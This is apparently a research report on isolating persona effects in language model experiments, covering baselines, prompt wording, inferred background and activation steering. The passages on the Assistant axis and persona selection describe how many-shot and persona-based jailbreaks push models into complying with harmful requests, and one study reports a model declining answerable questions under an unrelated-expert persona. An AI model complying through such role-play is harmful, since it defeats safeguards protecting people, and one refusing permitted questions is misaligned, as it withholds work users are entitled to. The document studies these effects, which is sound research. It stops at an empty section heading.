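# Isolating persona effects in language model experiments, and the trade-off with ecological realism

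## What a persona experiment tries to find out

A persona is a character, role or set of traits that someone makes a large language model take on, such as a cautious engineer, a ruthless trader or a patient tutor. Developers assign personas to give their products a consistent manner, and researchers assign them to study how models behave. A persona experiment measures how much of a model's behaviour comes from the persona and how much would have happened without it.

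A model helps run a company's servers, and its instructions begin with "You are a cautious engineer." A user asks it to install an untested update on the live payment system, and the model refuses. The persona may have caused the refusal, but the task alone might be enough, since many models would refuse to put untested code on a payment system whatever persona they were given. The model might also be responding to something earlier in the conversation, such as a report of last week's outage. Or the developer may have trained it to decline anything hard to undo, in which case it would refuse without a persona. A single refusal is consistent with all of these explanations, and several can be true at once.

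Telling them apart requires a few definitions. Experimenters usually assign the persona through the system prompt, which contains instructions that a developer places before the conversation and that users often don't see. They can also train the model further or use activation steering, which adds a vector to the network's internal activations while it runs. The task is what the model has to do, which here is to decide about the update. The context is everything else in the input, including earlier messages, background story, tools, other speakers, and format. The model default is what the trained model does in the same situation without an assigned persona.

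That default has its own character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) observes that models typically fall back on a helpful Assistant identity, which developers cultivate during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a product. Deleting the sentence about the engineer therefore leaves the Assistant character in place, so researchers have to choose what to compare a persona with.

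### Why a persona can steer a model at all

It is not obvious that one sentence about an engineer should alter a decision about a payment server. The usual explanation starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict how documents continue. People write most of those documents and appear in many of them, so the model needs some representation of people to predict well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to represent what each of them wants and knows.

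*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) compares a dialogue system to a performer in improvised theatre. The system maintains a distribution over characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than committing to one role in advance, and the distribution narrows as the conversation continues. A persona in the system prompt does much of this narrowing before the user types anything.

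Marks and his co-authors, writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, extend the idea to trained assistants. In the formal statement of the persona selection model, pre-training teaches a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Post-training then works like evidence. Each training example raises the weight of the hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given that answer and lowers the weight of the rest. What comes out is still a distribution, so both chance and the text in front of the model continue to affect which version of the Assistant appears. The authors explain many-shot jailbreaks in this way: a long run of examples in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests is overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies. (They use "persona" for any character a model can simulate, the Assistant included.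 Here the word means an assigned one.)

Research on model activations gives the account some support. Marks and colleagues cite Chen and others (2025), who found directions in a model's activations corresponding to traits such as sycophancy, and showed that system prompts, examples and training data all push activations along them. But Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the persona selection model is. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a recipe for a biological weapon as plain text, with no dialogue and no Assistant, the model changed the subject every time. Training can apparently fix some behaviour so firmly that it appears outside the Assistant's turns. A persona experiment may then find no effect on that behaviour, however well the model has absorbed the character.

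### The persona effect

Measuring what a persona does requires no theory of what a persona is. The persona effect is the difference in average behaviour between two conditions that differ only in the persona:

E[Y | persona, task, context] − E[Y | baseline, task, context]

Y is whatever the experimenter records, for instance 1 if the model refuses the update and 0 if it installs it. E[...] is the expected value, the average over all the outputs the model could produce, and the vertical bar means "given". The baseline is the comparison condition, which can have no persona, a neutral persona or a different one. Suppose the cautious engineer refuses in 80% of runs and the model without a persona refuses in 70%. The persona effect is then ten percentage points, and most of the engineer's refusals would have happened without the persona.

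Because the task and context are the same in both conditions, the subtraction cancels whatever they contribute by themselves. The measured effect still depends on them, however. The persona effect is ten points for this update in this conversation, but it might be zero for a request to restart an idle test machine.

The formula contains averages because a language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) of its answer from a probability distribution. The same prompt can yield a refusal on one run and an installation on the next, so a single run per condition is almost worthless as evidence. If the refusal rate is near one half and the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between two conditions with n runs each is about √(0.5/n). The 95% margin is roughly 44 percentage points either way with ten runs per condition, 18 with sixty, and a little over 4 with a thousand.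 Reducing it to the ten points in the invented example requires nearly 200 runs per condition.

Responses also need to be independent of one another. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, warns that answers collected within one conversation can influence each other, and recommends a new interaction for every response. He also lists sources of error that repetition doesn't remove, including updates to the model and small changes in the wording or order of the prompt. A thousand runs of "You are a cautious engineer" measure the effect of that sentence very precisely, but not whether "You are a careful engineer" would have the same effect.

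In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a language model shopped for wireless headphones on a consumer's behalf, over up to four turns with a second model that acted for the seller. The system prompt described the consumer, for example as a consultant who flies often and wants strong noise cancellation, but gave no budget. Alavi and Nozari wrote six such profiles, each meant to suggest a maximum price between $50 and $500, and ran each one 60 times. Another model then read the transcripts and estimated the most the buyer would pay. Its estimates rose almost exactly a dollar for every dollar of the intended price (slope 1.00, 95% interval 0.96 to 1.05). The slope was still 0.93 after occupation, lifestyle, possessions and financial vocabulary were removed from the transcripts. The profile had evidently changed how the model shopped, and the estimates did not depend only on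 the model repeating its description.

Differences between the six profiles are persona effects as the formula defines them, though each profile alters several attributes at once. A second comparison in the same study isolates the persona less well. The slope fell to 0.21 when the prompt replaced the description with a numerical budget and an order to keep it secret. Because these prompts changed more than the persona, the drop cannot be attributed to the persona alone. To check whether wording mattered, the study used three profiles at each price level and two prompt structures, and the overall slope stayed at 1.00 (interval 0.93 to 1.09). This is reasonable protection against a result that depends on one phrase, but it covers only one product and one kind of conversation.

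### Effect, portrayal and resemblance

Alavi and Nozari studied the shopping model itself, not whether real consultants shop for headphones this way. Research on personas often conflates three questions that need different evidence: whether the persona changes behaviour, whether the model portrays the persona faithfully, and whether the portrayal matches real people.

The size of a persona effect does not necessarily indicate how well the model portrays the persona. If the engineer prompt makes the model refuse every request, including a routine backup, the persona effect is large but the portrayal is bad, because a cautious engineer would want the backup. A model that is already careful by default might play the engineer well and show a persona effect of zero.

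To judge how well a model portrays a character, researchers need a standard, such as a written profile, a novel or a panel of raters. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that models tend to break character in long conversations, when the scenario changes, and when they have to simulate decisions, and that a prompt specifying only a style of speech does not prevent this.

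Testing whether a persona resembles real people requires data from real people, and a model may match those data only in part. Lin describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered a personality questionnaire as adults from the United States or South Korea. GPT-4 reproduced the differences between the two countries (GPT-3.5 showed no clear pattern), but the models' average ratings were biased upwards. So a model can get the contrast between two personas about right while getting the average rating for each wrong. This is a serious defect for someone who wants to replace survey respondents. A persona effect, however, is a difference between two conditions, so an error common to both cancels out.

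This report covers the first question, whether and by how much a persona changes what a model does. Portrayal and resemblance are only marginally relevant to it.

### Control and realism

An experiment has internal validity to the extent that the measured difference comes from what the experimenter changed. For language models, Lin describes this as attributing changes in responses to specific prompt manipulations or model configurations rather than to extraneous factors. External validity is how widely the result holds. Lin defines it as generalisation to human behaviour, which suits studies of how closely models resemble people. A broader definition from psychology is more useful for persona effects. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) describes external validity as whether a finding from one set of conditions and one group of participants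 also holds for other people, tasks and situations. The same definition works for language models if we add other models and prompts to that list.

Ecological realism means, more narrowly, how closely the setting, materials and possible responses in an experiment resemble those of real use. Psychologists usually discuss this as "ecological validity", which Schmuckler's encyclopedia entry *Ecological Validity* (2026) defines as the degree to which a research context is indicative of real-world environments or generalises to them. Kvavilashvili and Ellis, in a review of two decades of disputes over laboratory studies of memory, likewise split the concept into two properties, representativeness and generalizability. The two are related, but an elaborate replica of an office can produce results that hold nowhere else, and it is possible to predict a great deal from a bare multiple-choice question.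 It is safer to use "realism" for the resemblance and "transfer" for whether an effect measured in one setting predicts behaviour in another.

In 2001, Schmuckler divided ecological validity into three parts, which are the experimental setting, the stimuli and the responses that participants can give. This division fits persona experiments well. The setting may be an empty chat window or a working company system with files and tools. The stimuli may be short scenarios written by a researcher or requests that users actually sent. The model might have to pick option A or B, write free text, or carry out the task. An experiment can be realistic in one of these respects and artificial in the others. For example, experiments fairly often pair real user requests with a forced choice between two letters.

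The older literature uses "ecological validity" in a different sense. Egon Brunswik, who introduced the term in the 1940s, meant the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the object in the world that the cue stands for. An organism can rely on a cue with high ecological validity. To make experiments generalise, Brunswik proposed representative design, in which the researcher samples situations from the environment of interest, just as a pollster samples people. Holleman and colleagues trace the modern usage to a confusion of the two ideas. They also object that "the real world" has no defined properties, and ask researchers to name the particular context they want to generalise to. That is a fair request to make of persona research, because a customer-service bot and an agent that edits code are both real uses, and a result could easily hold for one and fail for the other.

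Control and realism conflict because each realistic detail is another possible cause of the behaviour being measured. For a single decision, giving the outage report to both the engineer and the baseline cancels the report's separate contribution. But the report may affect the engineer more than the baseline, and then the measured effect belongs to the combination of persona and report. Longer tasks make the causes harder to separate. If the engineer asks for a test on its first turn and the baseline does not, the two conditions have different histories by the fifth turn, and the later difference in behaviour comes partly from the persona and partly from test results that only one of them has seen. The experimenter can still attribute the whole difference to the persona, which started the sequence, but can no longer tell how much each step contributed. Cutting the task down to one decision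 with two options prevents the histories from diverging, but it also removes most of the task's resemblance to an engineer's job.

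## Changing the persona prompt and nothing else

The most direct way to measure a persona effect is to change the persona in the prompt and compare the answers. This works on any model that accepts text, including commercial models whose internals are closed to researchers. Changing only the persona is hard, because two persona descriptions can also differ in length, wording and position in the prompt, and each suggests unstated facts about the character.

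### Building the comparison

In the payment-server example, the experimenter starts with the task text, which contains the user's request, the state of the system and the answers the model may give. This text stays the same in every condition, down to the punctuation. The experimenter then writes a persona segment ("You are a cautious engineer.") and a baseline segment that replaces it in the other condition. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, built their prompts this way to compare methods of describing demographic groups. Both conditions need the same model version and the same temperature, which controls how random each choice of token is, and every run needs a new session.

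The experimenter also needs a rule for turning answers into numbers, preferably fixed before any results come in. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) asked a small Google model to classify a borrower whose debt payments took up 40% of income, which was a medium risk under the rules in the prompt. One version of the prompt asked for the classification first and the reasons on the next line. Some answers began with "High risk", worked through the calculation and then corrected themselves. The model was sometimes wrong when only the first line was scored, but right every time when the whole answer was. If a persona makes a model more talkative, scoring only the first line could therefore show an effect even when the model's decision hasn't changed.

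### What to compare the persona with

Suppose again that the cautious engineer refuses the update in 80% of runs. The persona effect then depends on the baseline, as these invented refusal rates show.

| Baseline | Refusals | Persona effect | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona text | 70% | 10 points | What happens if a developer adds this sentence to the product? |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 68% | 12 points | What happens if a developer replaces the usual role with this one? |
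| "You are a person." | 75% | 5 points | What do caution and engineering add, beyond casting the model as a human being? |
| "You are a reckless engineer." | 45% | 35 points | How much does behaviour change between opposite ends of the trait? |

None of these baselines is correct in general. The empty prompt suits a developer deciding whether to add the sentence, but it combines the effect of caution with the effect of assigning any character at all. The opposite persona controls for profession, because both prompts mention an engineer, and it usually gives the largest difference, but it can't show which persona changed the result. In the table, 25 of the 35 points lie between the reckless engineer and the empty prompt, so reporting only the 35 would attribute to caution a difference that came mostly from recklessness.

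Some evidence suggests that merely mentioning personal characteristics has an effect. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, told seven models a user's age, gender or ethnicity before asking them questions. (These personas describe the user, whereas elsewhere in this report the persona is the model's own role, but the problems of prompt design are the same.) One task was to judge whether the writer of a Reddit post had behaved badly. Demographic information lowered the models' agreement with the verdict of Reddit's users by up to seven percentage points, whichever group it indicated. Anyone who compared only one group with a prompt with no persona could easily have mistaken this for an effect of that group.

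Baselines that look neutral often have content too. Lutz and her co-authors looked for words that models use significantly more often when describing one group than when describing a reference group, and they followed earlier work in using White and male as the references. Their counts therefore measure distance from descriptions of White people and men, not from what a model writes by default. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a study of expert personas, used a baseline with no persona in the question. But the system prompt told the model that it was "a very intelligent assistant", so the study compared expert personas with a role that already asked for intelligence.

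The wording of the baseline matters even more in a study of city photographs. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL 8B, a small model that reads images, rate 50 urban scenes on a five-point scale from negative to positive. They wrote 24 personas, one for each combination of two genders, two income levels, two political leanings and three personalities, and had the model rate every photograph 50 times with each persona. It also rated each photograph five times without a persona. The team then compared the most common rating for each photograph with labels from human annotators, using macro F1, a score that averages accuracy over the categories and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

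The model's ratings matched human ratings as well or better without a persona than with one. When the model only had to separate negative scenes from the rest, it scored 0.862 without a persona and 0.807 with personas. With all five categories, it scored 0.433 without a persona and 0.309 with personas. The personas pushed ratings to the ends of the scale, where 77.8% fell, compared with about 65% without a persona and 35% for the human annotators.

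But the "no-persona" prompt told the model that it was "an impartial image annotator" and should judge "without any personal or demographic lens". That is also a role, and it could well discourage extreme ratings. Measuring how much of the gap comes from dropping the demographic details would require a prompt that doesn't ask for impartiality. The sample is also small. On the negative-or-not task, the 95% interval around the persona score extends about 0.12 either way, more than twice the gap. Da Silva and his co-authors acknowledge that comparing five ratings per photograph with nearly 1,200 is not symmetric. Agreement with a majority label is also a poor measure of whether a persona worked, since someone on a low income may well see a street differently from the majority.

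Comparisons between personas avoid these problems because the rest of the prompt was identical. On a scale from −2 to +2, the high-income personas gave an average rating of −0.04 and the low-income personas −0.32. Male and female personas both averaged −0.18. In this one model, income shifted the average rating by 0.28 points and gender didn't change it.

### One attribute at a time

Replacing "a cautious senior engineer" with "a reckless junior trader" in a prompt changes three attributes at once, so a difference in the results can't be attributed to any one of them. Changing a single attribute avoids this problem. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used single-attribute changes to examine the popular advice to tell a model that it is an expert. They reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance, and found that some had no condition without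 a persona and that 15 had tested only OpenAI models. They also objected that this work described what personas do but not what they should do, and proposed three requirements.

An expert persona should perform at least as well as no persona. Irrelevant attributes, such as a name, should make no difference. And relevant attributes should change performance in the direction they imply, so that a graduate does better than someone who left school at eleven. Write M(p, T) for the share of correct answers on task T under persona p, and ∅ for the empty persona. The metric for experts is a persona effect with an empty baseline:

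Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T)

Adv should be zero or more for an expert persona. The robustness metric is the lowest Adv among a group of irrelevant personas, such as twelve names, and should be zero. The fidelity metric is for relevant attributes and uses Kendall's τ to compare the expected ranking of personas with the observed one. τ is the number of pairs in the expected order minus the number in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. Six levels of education make 15 pairs, so if 12 are in the expected order and 3 are reversed, τ is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6.

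The experiment covered nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and 27 tasks with 21,575 questions on facts, reasoning and mathematics. Some expert personas were fixed for a whole task ("an expert in biology"). For others, a Gemma model wrote a new expert persona for each question at one of three levels of specialisation, such as "history", "ancient history" and "Minoan civilization". The irrelevant personas had one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours.

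Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama 3.1 70B improved on 37% of tasks when given moderately specialised expert personas, but Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks when given highly specialised expert personas, twice as many as it improved on.

Irrelevant persona details, such as names and colours, significantly changed performance on 14% to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse, and the largest drops were close to 30 percentage points. These shares probably overstate how often any particular name matters, because the worst of twelve names will tend to score below the baseline by chance alone. In a regression over all models and tasks, which doesn't have this problem, irrelevant personas also lowered accuracy on average. Larger models were no more robust than small ones.

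The results for relevant attributes were weaker. Accuracy rose with the persona's education level in 51% to 88% of tasks for the largest Llama and Gemma models, but the smaller models and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant relation. In most tasks, expert personas from the right field did about as well as those from the wrong one. On average, accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points with each step up in education, 0.8 in specialisation and 0.2 in closeness of field.

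The personas written for individual questions have a further complication. One of them was an expert in the "properties of the ceiling function". A model that reads this learns what the question is about, and the hint could help it whether or not it takes on the role. A sentence such as "This question concerns properties of the ceiling function" would be a suitable control, since it supplies the topic without the expert. (Persona wording that points to the measured action itself causes a related problem, which belongs with experiments that vary the task.)

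Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried to make the models meet their requirements by telling them to ignore irrelevant attributes, or by having them answer without a persona first and then revise the answer in character. These methods brought the effect of names and colours closer to zero on the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, but lowered performance on the smaller ones. Revising an earlier answer also made relevant attributes matter less, probably because the model stayed close to its first answer.

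They gave each persona only one attribute so that they could isolate its effect. They acknowledge that real applications often combine several attributes, and that the study can't show how an expert who also has a name, an age and a temperament would perform. Isolating a trait within a long profile requires separate experiments, which a later section describes.

Basil and colleagues, at the Wharton School, tested twelve prompt conditions on harder questions. The conditions were a baseline, eight experts (such as "a world-class expert in Physics") and three personas with little knowledge (a layperson, a young child and a four-year-old who believes the moon is made of cheese). The questions were 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice items in biology, physics and chemistry from the GPQA Diamond benchmark, and 300 items in engineering, law and chemistry from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Six models that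 have since been superseded, from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered each question 25 times per condition.

On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona improved on the baseline for any model, even when the expertise matched the question. The only significant gain was 9.8 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash as the young child. Basil and colleagues regard this as a quirk of that model, but with so many comparisons it may be chance. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models gained nothing from any expert persona, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did modestly better with all five tested there (by 8.9 points as the engineer). The ignorant personas often reduced accuracy, but the child and the toddler were also described as confused or mistaken, so their prompts were close to instructions to answer wrongly.

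When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the persona of an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.6 of the 25 attempts per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. An average accuracy score does not distinguish these refusals from a decline in the model's ability at physics. The persona had made the model less willing to answer, which is arguably a fairly faithful portrayal of such an expert.

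The two studies mostly agree about expert personas, although their results seem to conflict. In the regression by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, expert personas fixed for a whole task gave a small gain that was not significant, while those written for each question gave clear gains. The Wharton personas were all fixed. Both results are compatible with the word "expert" having little effect and information about the topic having more.

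### Wording, length and position

Researchers write several versions of the persona prompt to check that an effect doesn't depend on one particular sentence. Lutz and colleagues sampled 47 earlier papers and found that the prompts varied in two main ways. Prompts assigned the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman") or through an interview in which the persona had already answered questions about herself. They gave the demographic information as a plain description, as labelled categories ("a person of gender 'female'") or through a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia".

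The researchers tested all nine combinations, with two phrasings of each, on five open models. The models wrote self-descriptions for 15 demographic groups and answered opinion questions for eight of them. Every model produced the fewest group-specific words, many of them stereotypes, when the prompt used an interview format or surnames. In the model that best matched human survey answers, the interview format reduced the distance from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt stated the demographics openly (random answers scored 0.25). Which groups a model appears to stereotype, and how badly, therefore depends partly on how the researcher introduces them.

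Switching between the two phrasings of a prompt made no significant difference to the gaps between groups in group-specific words, but switching from descriptions to surnames narrowed those gaps in all five models. Testing only paraphrases can therefore make an effect seem more robust than it is, because it may appear with every paraphrase and still disappear in another format.

A new format can also change the persona. The surname Jeanbaptiste was meant to suggest a Black American, but one model portrayed Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a 35-year-old history enthusiast from Paris. Averaging over versions makes sense only if they describe the same character, which someone has to check by reading the outputs.

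Prompt length also needs a control. A page of biography adds several hundred words to an empty prompt, and the model's behaviour may change because of the added length. The usual remedy is to give the baseline a text of similar length and form without the relevant content. For one-sentence personas, the sentences about names and colours in *Principled Personas* can serve this purpose. "Your favorite color is green" is irrelevant to mathematics, yet sentences like it reduced accuracy on average. If a cautious-engineer prompt reduced accuracy by the same amount, the drop would not be evidence that caution mattered.

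Weeber and colleagues conveyed the same user attributes to models in six ways. Names in the user's message and long, artificially generated conversation histories caused the largest departures from the no-persona baseline. But explicit statements in the user's message, such as "I am 27 years old", most often produced significant differences between groups, in 20 of 24 combinations of task and attribute. Names in the system prompt did so in only 1 of 24, and real conversation histories, the most natural of the six, in 9. On two tasks, the difference between Black and White users reversed direction depending on whether the model had an explicit statement of the user's ethnicity or only a conversation history. Weeber and colleagues suspect that explicit statements exaggerate how much models personalise their answers in normal use.

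Weeber and colleagues attribute the contrast between 20 and 1 partly to position, since the user's message comes after the system prompt. The two conditions also differ in content, so the figures alone can't establish that position contributed. Weeber and colleagues note that Neumann and others found the opposite in 2025, with more bias when the information was in the system prompt. It isn't settled which position has the stronger effect. An experimenter can keep the persona in one place throughout or, better, test both positions and report the results separately.

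Even the way a prompt is divided into messages can change a model's answers. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to name the best music album ever, after telling it something about the user. When one message said that the user was Nigerian and the next asked the question, the model's answer varied between runs, with five different albums in one batch of 50 runs. When both sentences were in one message, or the information came in an uploaded file, it named the same album in all 300 runs.

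The model also recommended Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon* despite a stated dislike of it in 4% of 50 runs when the dislike came in a separate message, but never in 300 runs with a single message or a file. The test used one small model and one light-hearted question at a high temperature, but it is enough to show that a persona delivered in a file and a baseline typed into the chat are not a fair comparison.

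### Facts the prompt leaves out

Suppose an experimenter asks a model whether to put money into a risky start-up, after telling it either "You are a wealthy investor" or "You are an investor of modest means". The two persona prompts have the same form and position and are about the same length. The model says yes more often as the wealthy investor, even when the prompts are paraphrased. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) explains why this doesn't show that wealth made the difference.

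Human participants have an age, a career and a bank balance before an experiment begins, and random assignment balances these across conditions. A simulated person has only the attributes in the prompt and whatever the model fills in. In the text a model learns from, wealthy investors tend to be older and more experienced, so changing the stated wealth also changes the age and experience the model is likely to fill in.

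Gui and Toubia demonstrated this with a shopping experiment. They gave GPT-4o-mini 40 grocery products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the normal price, and asked it to fill in details missing from the prompt. As the price rose, the model supplied a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing brand and a later expiry date. They then asked the model whether the customer would buy, and put similar questions to 1,000 people recruited to represent the US population. People bought less as prices rose, whereas the model's purchases first rose and then fell. A plausible reason is that the model treated a higher price as a sign of a more expensive shop or a better product, but the details it supplied when asked don't prove that it made the same assumption when answering the purchase question.

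The same reasoning can be written out for the investor. Let u stand for everything the prompt leaves open, w for the wealthy persona and m for the modest one. The average answer under a persona is the average over the backgrounds that the persona suggests, and the difference between the two personas splits into two sums:

E[Y | w] − E[Y | m] = Σ P(u | w) (E[Y | w, u] − E[Y | m, u]) + Σ (P(u | w) − P(u | m)) E[Y | m, u]

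The first sum is the effect of wealth with the background held constant, and the second is the effect of the change in the assumed background. Suppose the model treats 80% of wealthy investors as experienced but only 30% of investors of modest means, and that experienced investors back the start-up 60% of the time and novices 20%, whatever their wealth. The wealthy persona then backs the start-up in 52% of runs and the modest one in 32%. The first sum is zero, so the 20-point persona effect comes entirely from the assumed difference in experience.

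The 20-point difference is still a valid measure of the effect of changing the sentence. A company that plans to put "You are a wealthy investor" into a product needs to know this total effect, including the part that comes from assumed experience. The mistake is to attribute the total to wealth. Single-attribute prompts encourage this mistake because they state only one attribute.

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguity. Their shopping prompt can be read as a question about what a customer does when someone sets the price at random, or about what a customer does when the price happens to be high, with all that a high price normally implies. In causal notation, these are P(Y | do(D)) and P(Y | D), where D is the price and do() marks an intervention. The two questions have different correct answers, so no model, however capable, can answer both correctly from the same prompt.

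Their remedy, which they call unblinding, is to tell the model about the experiment. The revised prompt stated that the researchers drew the price at random from a given range and that the customer saw only one price. For GPT-4o-mini, the average gap between simulated and human purchase rates fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, and the other OpenAI models they tested improved by 1% to over 60%. Models they had trained further on the survey data also did best with unblinded prompts.

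The blinded prompt gave the model the role of a customer, and the unblinded prompt made it "an expert in predicting customer behavior". The role changed along with the information about the experiment, so the gain can't be attributed to unblinding alone.

This remedy has a narrower use in persona research. A researcher could tell the model that an investor's wealth was set at random, independently of age and experience, and ask what the investor would do. The model would then be predicting the investor's behaviour instead of acting as the investor. That suits researchers who want to simulate people, but it doesn't show how an assistant behaves once a developer has given it the persona.

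The alternative is to state the background. If both prompts describe a 55-year-old with twenty years of experience and no debts, the model is less likely to infer age, experience or debt from wealth. But the experiment then measures the effect of wealth only among experienced, debt-free 55-year-olds, and the effect might differ among young novices. To get a general answer, the experimenter has to sample many backgrounds, run each one with both levels of wealth and average the differences. That average will depend on which backgrounds were sampled.

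Each added fact also draws the model's attention. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a competing brand as $8.26, the simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola at or below that price and never above it, although real shoppers often don't know what the other brand costs. In another test, they gradually added detail to the customer descriptions. With 14 demographic facts, the error against real purchase rates was 22.5 percentage points. It fell to 9.7 when they added a score for how easily the person spends money, then rose to 19.3 as the description grew to 30 items. They added the items in only one order, so the effect of the number of facts can't be separated from the effect of the particular facts. Still, it would be risky to assume that a fuller description of the investor makes the experiment more realistic.

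## Setting a persona inside the model

A persona prompt adds words, an instruction and length as well as a character, and careful controls remove only part of their influence. Activation steering avoids this problem because the model receives the same text in both conditions, and the experimenter instead changes the numbers the model computes as it processes that text.

### How steering works

As a language model processes a token, each layer reads and updates a vector of several thousand numbers called the residual stream. Adding a fixed vector to the residual stream can make a trait stronger in the output. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and co-authors, named such vectors "persona vectors" and built them from short descriptions of traits.

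To build a vector for caution, the experimenter has the model answer a set of questions under system prompts that ask for caution, then answer the same questions under prompts that ask for recklessness or for nothing in particular. The experimenter records h at a chosen layer, averages it over each set of answers and subtracts:

v = mean(h | cautious) − mean(h | not cautious)

Both averages contain the content of the questions, so most of it cancels. The experimenter then discards those prompts, gives the model only the request about the payment server, and adds the vector at every token:

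h' = h + αv

The strength α is zero at the natural baseline, where the model is unchanged, and negative values push away from caution. Suppose a toy model's h has only two numbers, and its average is (3, 1) for cautious answers and (1, 1) for the others. Then v is (2, 0), and α = 0.5 changes an activation of (0.5, 4) to (1.5, 4). The second number, which might represent the topic, stays the same.

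The last step is to measure behaviour. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which steered a model in economic games, took three separate measurements: another model's rating of how strongly each response expressed the trait, the position of the response's activations along v, and the actual choice, such as how many dollars the model shared. A steered model can sound generous but still keep the money, so the first two measurements can't replace the third.

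Steering removes the persona text from the test, but the text still shapes the steering vector v. Any consistent difference between the two sets of answers goes into the vector, including the persona's profession, the length of the answers and a habit of hedging.

### The Assistant axis

Lu and colleagues used this method to locate the model's default persona among other characters. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles and had three open-weight models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, answer 240 questions under each prompt. Each model gave 1,200 answers per role, and the team dropped those in which it didn't take on the role. The average activations of the roles differed mainly along one dimension, with bards and ghosts towards one end and reviewers and consultants towards the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' extreme. The team then defined the Assistant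 axis as the default's average activation minus the average over all the roles.

Lu and colleagues used the axis to test how persona-based jailbreaks work. These prompts tell the model to play someone who would comply with a harmful request. They succeeded in 65% to 89% of cases, against 0.5% to 4.5% when the model got the harmful question alone. In two of the models, Lu and colleagues kept the activations from falling below a set point on the axis while leaving the jailbreak in the prompt. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four capability benchmarks, though this figure is probably inflated because they picked the best of many settings. A good part of the persona text's effect therefore seems to have depended on the axis, which comparing prompts could not have revealed.

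A model's unsteered position on the axis can also change during a conversation. In simulated conversations with no system prompt, coding and writing requests kept the models close to the Assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them away from it. Adding a vector in the tenth turn of such a conversation therefore shifts the model from a different starting point than adding it in the first, so the steered and unsteered conditions need the same conversation history.

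A position on the axis also does not identify a character. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon prompt led to more harmful answers. When Lu and colleagues steered Llama and Gemma strongly away from the Assistant, the models began to write mystical, theatrical prose, in a persona that nobody had specified.

### What else a direction changes

Too much steering damages the output. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), trait expression peaked at moderate strengths, while coherence and relevance fell steadily as strength rose. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) found that expression of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) rose nearly linearly with strength, with negligible loss of fluency up to the strongest setting tested. Experimenters therefore have to test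 several strengths and score coherence at each, or they may mistake garbled answers for a change in personality.

According to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), models show some traits by default, take on others when steered, and resist a third group. If steering changes nothing, the model may already show the trait or may be resisting it.

The main threat to isolation is that a steering vector also changes traits other than its target. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects came from the particular directions used, not from disturbing the network in general. A single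 pattern, elaborate versus terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects. An engineer persona steered towards caution might therefore also explain more and take more initiative, and either could affect what happens to the update.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, found that steering a model's personality trait can have side effects as large as the intended effect. When they steered Llama-3-8B towards openness, its openness score was 3.1 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 5, than when they steered it away, and its neuroticism score was 3.5 points lower. After they made the five trait vectors exactly perpendicular, so that none contained a component of another, the differences were still 2.9 and 3.0 points.

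*PERSONA* (2026) reports much cleaner steering than Bhandari and colleagues do. Its vector for nervousness also moved carelessness, but by only 18% as much. The gap between the two results is smaller than it looks, because Bhandari and colleagues report the worst of four side effects for each trait, while the 18% is for one pair of traits. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* found that Big Five vectors were already almost perpendicular, and that removing the remaining overlap hardly changed behaviour. The angle between two vectors is evidently a poor guide to whether the traits will move together, so researchers have to measure the other traits in the output.

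### Personality and capability

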